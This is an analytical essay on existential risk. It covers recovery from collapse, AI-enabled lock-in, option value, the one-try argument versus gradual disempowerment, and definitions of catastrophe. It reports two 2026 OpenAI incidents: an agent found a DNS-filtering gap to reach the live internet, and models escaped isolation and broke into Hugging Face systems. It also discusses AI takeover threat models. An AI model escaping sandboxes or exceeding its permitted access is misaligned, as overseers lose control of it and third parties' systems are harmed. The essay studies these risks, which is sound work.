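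Rodriguez left estimating the chance of indefinite stagnation for later work, so the study supports a low e but provides little evidence about q. Few others have studied the subject. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else.

Some historical evidence bears on q. In a discussion of pandemics reproduced in *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), Ord notes that the great bubonic plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck. Civilisation there faltered and then recovered. This shows that a society can lose a large part of its population without collapsing, but not that it can rebuild after a collapse.

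Rodriguez notes that many societies have collapsed and never recovered, while humanity as a whole carried on. Their neighbours kept farming, writing and trading, so survivors and later settlers could learn from them. After a global collapse, survivors would have no such neighbours to learn from.

The origins of farming are better evidence. Ord observes that people developed agriculture independently in the Middle East, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and the Americas. People who lost it could probably invent it again, and most survivors would not need to, because they would already know about crops. Industry is a harder case, because it arose once and spread from there, and no earlier technological civilisation is known. The evidence suggests that permanent collapse is unlikely, but it is much weaker for the return of industry than for the survival of people.

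### How AI could hold an institution fixed

After a collapse there may be nobody trying to prevent recovery, whereas the rulers of a dystopia may be working hard to prevent change. In the past such rulers have always failed eventually, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. They failed because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, supporters rebelled, or new technologies changed what people valued.

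Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes of change. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that removing these causes would be feasible, but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

The founders of a permanent institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves gaps that its writers can't fill after they die, just as nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. The founders could instead store an AI that had learned in detail what they wanted, and later officials could ask it about new cases.

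Digital storage makes exact copies possible, and comparing copies corrects random errors. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of a piece of data, each with a 1% chance of damage between checks, and restores the version that most of them share. The majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 checks, and each extra pair of copies makes this much rarer. Backups around the world would protect the data from any local disaster.

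The institution would also need AI workers that pursue the stored goals. Making AI do this is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires only an easier version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive checks. They expect misaligned systems to end up in control if people build advanced AI without solving alignment.

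Even a well-aligned worker has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals, so the institution could often reset workers to a version it had already tested. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more. If the copies kept disagreeing about an argument, the institution could ban that argument. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

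Finally, the institution would have to resist its enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power. Its AI soldiers and police would not age or join a rebellion, and they could watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, and the authors expected the price to fall. A powerful alien civilisation could still disrupt the institution if the two met, and usable resources would eventually run out.

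### Would the lock-in last?

The authors are confident that a society could store its goals and resist enemies, but less confident about alignment and drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years.

Their argument is weakest on drift. Majority votes among copies can correct random damage, but not a flaw that all the copies share. If an AI's values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, every copy might respond to the same new experience in the same unexpected way. The authors accept that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They also suggest that institutions that allow open moral inquiry might all come to behave in similar ways, in which case the founders' values would matter less.

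The assumption of uncontested power may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways of keeping it for another 20, and gets AGI within those 20 years. They also suggest that a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of space between rival groups could last indefinitely without any single ruler.

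To be an existential catastrophe, a dystopia must last for most of the future. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each century would last 100,000 years on average, far longer than any in history, but only a ten-thousandth of the billion years the Earth has left. To have a good chance of lasting through most of those years, its chance of falling would have to be less than about 1 in 10 million per century. Thorstad's critics need a safe state that is about as stable to justify Bostrom's largest claims. Exact copies and constant checks give some reason to think a regime could be this stable. No one has offered as much reason to think a collapse would last that long.

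*AGI and Lock-in* also applies the arithmetic of constant risk to lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it will eventually enter one. This is a reason to expect some kind of lock-in, but not a reason to expect a dystopia. The stable state could be good, such as a lasting guarantee of basic rights, and entering it first would keep society out of the bad ones.

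### The case for keeping options open

If people may soon be able to make their choices permanent, they have a reason not to choose too early. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed. Since our understanding of value may be confused, he sees great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open while we can still learn.

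Ord builds a strategy on this idea, which *what is existential security* quotes at length from his book. Humanity should first reach existential security, where risk is low and stays low. It could then take time to work out what it wants, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only then try to achieve it. *For A Deep Reflection* takes up the proposal and calls this the most important decision humanity will ever make.

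Each year we delay, we lose some of our potential because the expansion of the universe carries whole galaxies beyond our reach. Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a century of reflection would lose one part in 50 million. A 0.01% risk of catastrophe during that century would mean an expected loss 5,000 times as large, so it makes sense for security to come before reflection.

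The Long Reflection would need limited lock-in, since someone would have to stop impatient groups from settling the question by force. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But whoever ran it would have many of the tools of a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill and Assadi propose more modest measures, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

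### When waiting is worth it

Economists had studied such choices well before Bostrom and Ord. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its benefits were uncertain. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, losing the chance to use that knowledge is a reason against developing now, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

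Suppose an irrevocable step has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Taking it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Waiting reduces the value by 10 but reveals whether the step is good, so the decision-maker takes it only if it is. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

The advantage comes entirely from learning. If the wait reveals nothing, the decision-maker will take the same gamble later and lose 10 to the delay, so waiting is worth only 10. Partial learning gives results in between. If the wait produces a verdict that is equally reliable for good and bad steps, and right with probability a, then waiting and following it is worth 100a − 50, so the verdict must be right more than 70% of the time for waiting to beat acting now.

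Waiting is also worth less if disaster could happen in the meantime. Suppose waiting would reveal the answer for certain, but there is a 50% chance of losing everything first, which would leave a value of zero before subtracting 10 for the delay. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20, the same as acting now, and any greater danger makes waiting the worse choice. This assumes that acting now removes the danger. If the same disaster could still happen afterwards, acting now would be worth less than 20, and waiting might still be better.

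Disputes about delaying advanced AI depend on the same quantities. Ord told Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, which would keep open the option of building superintelligence later. He accepted that a moratorium could backfire if computing power accumulated and many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. People who expect AI to protect humanity from other dangers will also count those dangers as a reason against delay. Even if building superintelligence is irreversible, that doesn't settle the dispute, because an existential catastrophe during the delay would be irreversible too.

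### Who would choose later

In the worked example, the same decision-maker waits, learns and then chooses. With humanity's future, other people will make the later choice, and they may care no more about what is good than the immortal dictator mentioned earlier. MacAskill and Assadi add that future decision-makers who expected moral arguments to change their minds might bind themselves in advance to using their resources for their original purpose.

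This weakens the argument that survival is valuable because it keeps options open. Survivors could still choose almost any future, and extinction would remove that choice. Bostrom suggests in a note that humanity should ideally keep the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that it decided after long deliberation that this was best. But an option has value only if someone would use it well. If the people who decided later took the step in the example only when it was harmful, waiting would be worth −0.4 × 100 − 10 = −50.

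Bostrom's argument allows for this, because he wants future people to be inclined to use their powers wisely and to have uncorrupted values. Survival alone does not guarantee either. In the example, raising later decision-makers' chance of judging correctly from 80% to 90% adds 10 to the value of waiting, as much as removing the loss from waiting would.

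## Is AI failure one irreversible event?

Waiting and learning help only while people can still correct their mistakes. Some writers expect AI to end that ability at a single moment, when a system first becomes able to defeat humanity. Others expect people to lose that ability gradually. Both sides think the loss could be permanent, but they disagree about how many chances people would have to prevent it.

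Ord's definition of a catastrophe suggests a single moment, but it leaves open how quickly one would arrive. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes a passage in which Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes sets of events that are bad only when taken together. In the two-state model, civilisation always enters the ended state at a particular moment, even if the decline took a century. Concluding that people will get only one chance requires an argument about AI itself.

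### The one-try argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI failure would be one irreversible event. They divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them only in the first period, because in the second a system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. Methods tested in the first period therefore have to work on the first attempt in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs. They think AI is harder because engineers understand the parts of a probe much better than anyone understands the inside of a trained model.

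The argument has three premises:

- There is a sharp threshold between systems that people could defeat and systems that they couldn't.
- Lessons from systems below the threshold transfer poorly to systems above it.
- Nobody can correct a misaligned system once it has crossed the threshold.

One reason to doubt the sharp threshold is that an AI's power to defeat humanity depends on how strong the defenders are. A system that could have overpowered the world of 2020 might lose to defenders whose own AI is almost as good. But gradual progress doesn't rule out a threshold, since an army that grows by one soldier a day still becomes strong enough to win the war at some point. And the defenders' AI helps only if it is on their side. If developers built it by the same methods as the attacker, it may have the same faults.

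In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known reply to the claim that lessons from weaker systems won't transfer to stronger ones. He agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that developers can still learn a good deal from earlier experiments and failures. For example, they can train a weak model to deceive people and then try out remedies on it. But some faults may appear only when a system could succeed in taking control from people. A system that expects such an attempt to fail has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what a stronger system would do.

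Suppose the first system above the threshold has a 50% chance of failing disastrously. Half of that risk comes from faults that weaker systems share, and half from faults that appear only above the threshold. If developers learn to remove every shared fault by practicing on weaker systems, the risk falls to 25%, and more such practice won't reduce it further. The dispute is over how much of the risk comes from faults that appear only above the threshold, and no experiment on weaker systems can measure that directly.

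If the threshold is the ability to defeat humanity, the premise that nobody could correct the system is close to true by definition. But a system might have that ability and not use it, and one with slightly wrong goals might still let people change them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely because of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Developers hope to train systems that accept correction anyway. If they succeed, a system could be misaligned in other ways without causing a catastrophe.

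If all three premises are true, "one try" is too optimistic, because every developer that crosses the threshold has to succeed unless an early success stops later attempts. By the survival formula, five developers with independent 90% chances of success have only a 59% chance of all succeeding. But if lessons transfer well, the argument establishes little more than that nobody can learn from a fatal mistake after making it. That is true of every absorbing state and doesn't show that the mistake is likely.

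### Catastrophe by accumulation

The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events. The alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Researchers usually classify these smaller disruptions as ethical or social risks. They include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and the displacement of workers. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, contrasted his worries about existential risk with the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Under the accumulative hypothesis, the harms Gebru is concerned about could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

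The mechanism depends on connections between systems. False information might weaken trust in elections and banks, so that a later cyberattack on a bank causes a panic that a more trusting society would have avoided. The panic would then leave the government with less money and authority to deal with the next shock. If a society starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a shock it can't recover from, and each unrepaired disruption multiplies this chance by ten, the chance after three disruptions is 1 in 10 a year. The shock that ends the society may be ordinary, and anyone who studied only that shock would miss most of the cause.

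In this example, repairing all three disruptions brings the risk back to 1 in 10,000. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to estimate how close a society is to collapse. The hypothesis also requires a reason why the collapse would be permanent, and the evidence on recovery discussed earlier makes permanence hard to show.

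*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. People may still vote and choose what to buy, but with less effect. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages.

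Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, and none requires an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone. A firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy.

One objection is that people would notice they were losing power, and that AI systems that did what their users wanted could warn them and help them organise. But noticing may not be enough if anyone who slows down alone loses out. It is harder to show that the loss of power would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions to AI is not itself permanent disempowerment, because people may keep realistic ways to take the decisions back. People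 have often regained power from unresponsive institutions, but they did it partly through strikes, mutinies and refusals to pay tax, which work only while the institutions need the people taking part. This gives Kulveit and his co-authors a reason to expect this loss of power to be harder to reverse than earlier ones, but does not prove it would be permanent.

Decisive and accumulative catastrophes both end in an irrecoverable state, but a slow decline gives people more opportunities to intervene. If they can make five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, they have an 83% chance of stopping the decline, compared with 30% for a single attempt. This advantage disappears if the same obstacle, such as competition between states, would block all five attempts.

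### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will produce a sudden, decisive event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, especially where errors are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that people decide what a system may control and will usually want to see it work reliably on less important tasks first.

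Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harms nobody predicted. Their proposals include AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against misuse. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

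This is a good answer to the accumulative hypothesis, in which society gradually loses its resilience, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because recovery requires people who are still free to act. The two policies can also conflict. Spreading advanced AI among many developers removes a single point of failure, but if there is a dangerous threshold, it also increases the number of attempts that have to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defences against one set of risks may make the other worse. They resolve the conflict by judging that superintelligence escaping control is the less plausible danger, so their policy still depends on a forecast.

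### OpenAI's pause

A 2026 failure at OpenAI is a useful test of what each side can learn from experience. On September 20, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching a stored copy of the web. The company's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to a company report quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

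The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected the incident within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its revised safeguards, including a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

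Supporters of resilience can point out that one safeguard failed, another caught the failure, and OpenAI corrected it in less than two weeks. The company also seems to have learned from an earlier escape. In July, its models had escaped isolation during a cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI began its security response on July 5, a day after an internal service that the agents had been using to exchange messages broke down. In September, a person was reviewing the escape within 20 minutes. But what the company learned in July did not prevent this second escape 11 weeks later.

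Yudkowsky and Soares also expect failures that people can correct before the threshold, so the pause is little evidence against their view. Suppose someone gives the one-try view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks a corrected failure like this has a 90% chance of happening if the view is right and a 95% chance if it is wrong. Seeing one should lower their confidence in the view only to about 49%.

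The published account gives no sign that the agent tried to resist the shutdown, so the episode doesn't test whether people could stop a system that did. With such a system, a delay of two and a half hours could be far too long. A faster halt would help, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done or stop other systems from acting on its outputs. Still, the one-try side can't infer that the next escape will be fatal, or that the new safeguards will fail on stronger models. Better evidence would come from seeing whether safeguards that developers built after one generation's failures work on a much more capable generation.

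The episode also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption, because both escapes happened in OpenAI's research systems, where cautious customers have no influence. OpenAI says that research sometimes uses larger set-ups than public products do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

### Counting both routes

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to put these disagreements into one calculation. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if C happens. The total existential risk is then

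P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C).

If a catastrophe has a 10% probability and humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from it, the probability of permanent loss through such a catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent loss without one, perhaps through gradual disempowerment, the total is 4%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

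With these numbers, three-quarters of the total risk comes from permanent loss without a catastrophe. Halving that risk reduces the total from 4% to 2.5%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe reduces it only to 3.5%, as does raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95%. If accumulated damage from erosion cuts the chance of recovery to 60%, the total rises to 7%, even if a catastrophe is no more likely.

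Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Q is close to zero once a misaligned superintelligence exists, so nearly all the effort should go into preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor want to raise Q, while Kulveit and his co-authors worry mainly about the second part of the sum. The formula can't settle which of them is right, but it shows that an estimate based only on sudden catastrophes omits part of the risk.

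Q can also mislead as a measure of progress. For example, the 10% chance of catastrophe might consist of an 8% chance of a mild one, from which humanity always recovers, and a 2% chance of a severe one, from which it recovers half the time. If better safeguards prevent all the mild catastrophes and a quarter of the severe ones, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 90% to 50%, even though the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers falls from 1% to 0.75%.

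### When is it too late?

People may not know whether they have passed the point of no return. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a case called Secret lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner core knows this. Everyone else might reasonably keep hoping for as long as humanity exists.

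Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. By this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but people outside the inner core can't be sure of it, because a similar regime might happen to fall after ten years, and then its takeover would not have been one. Even helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe, if it changed which people were born later and so led to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. Greaves finds this a little strange but possibly correct, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and the definition gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads.

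The alternative is to define the catastrophe by a large loss of expected value, which people can try to judge beforehand. The difficulty is separating causing a loss from learning about one. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0 if it doesn't, and people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected value is then 90. If they discover that the regime is permanent, their estimate drops to 0, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would cause. Discovering that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so by this test the expected value stays at 90.

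Whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on how one describes it. The expected value of the future falls by 10% if the event is "a dictatorship takes over", but by 100% if it is "a dictatorship takes over and can never fall". Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%, so only the second description would qualify.

The expected-value definition does not require a true absorbing state. Greaves imagines another dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. With the same values, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later overthrow the dictatorship. Under the definition based on actual loss, an early escape would mean no existential catastrophe had happened. The expected loss also does not have to come from permanent damage. Greaves describes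 a sadist who creates and tortures more people in the 21st century than are expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. Adding permanence to the definition as a separate condition would exclude this case.

Gradual decline is hard to classify under any definition that requires a single event. If ten steps each remove 20% of the remaining expected value, together they remove about 89% of the original, though no step removes half. One of Greaves's definitions avoids this problem by comparing the objective chances at the start and end of a period, so a catastrophe can take place over the whole period. Under that definition, a slow loss of control could be an existential catastrophe without the decisive moment that Ord's wording requires.

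Expected loss is more useful than actual loss to someone deciding whether to act, because they have to choose before they know the outcome. But they may still be unable to tell whether it is too late. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. People who resist a permanent regime may waste their efforts, but people who give up because they wrongly think a regime is permanent may help make it so.
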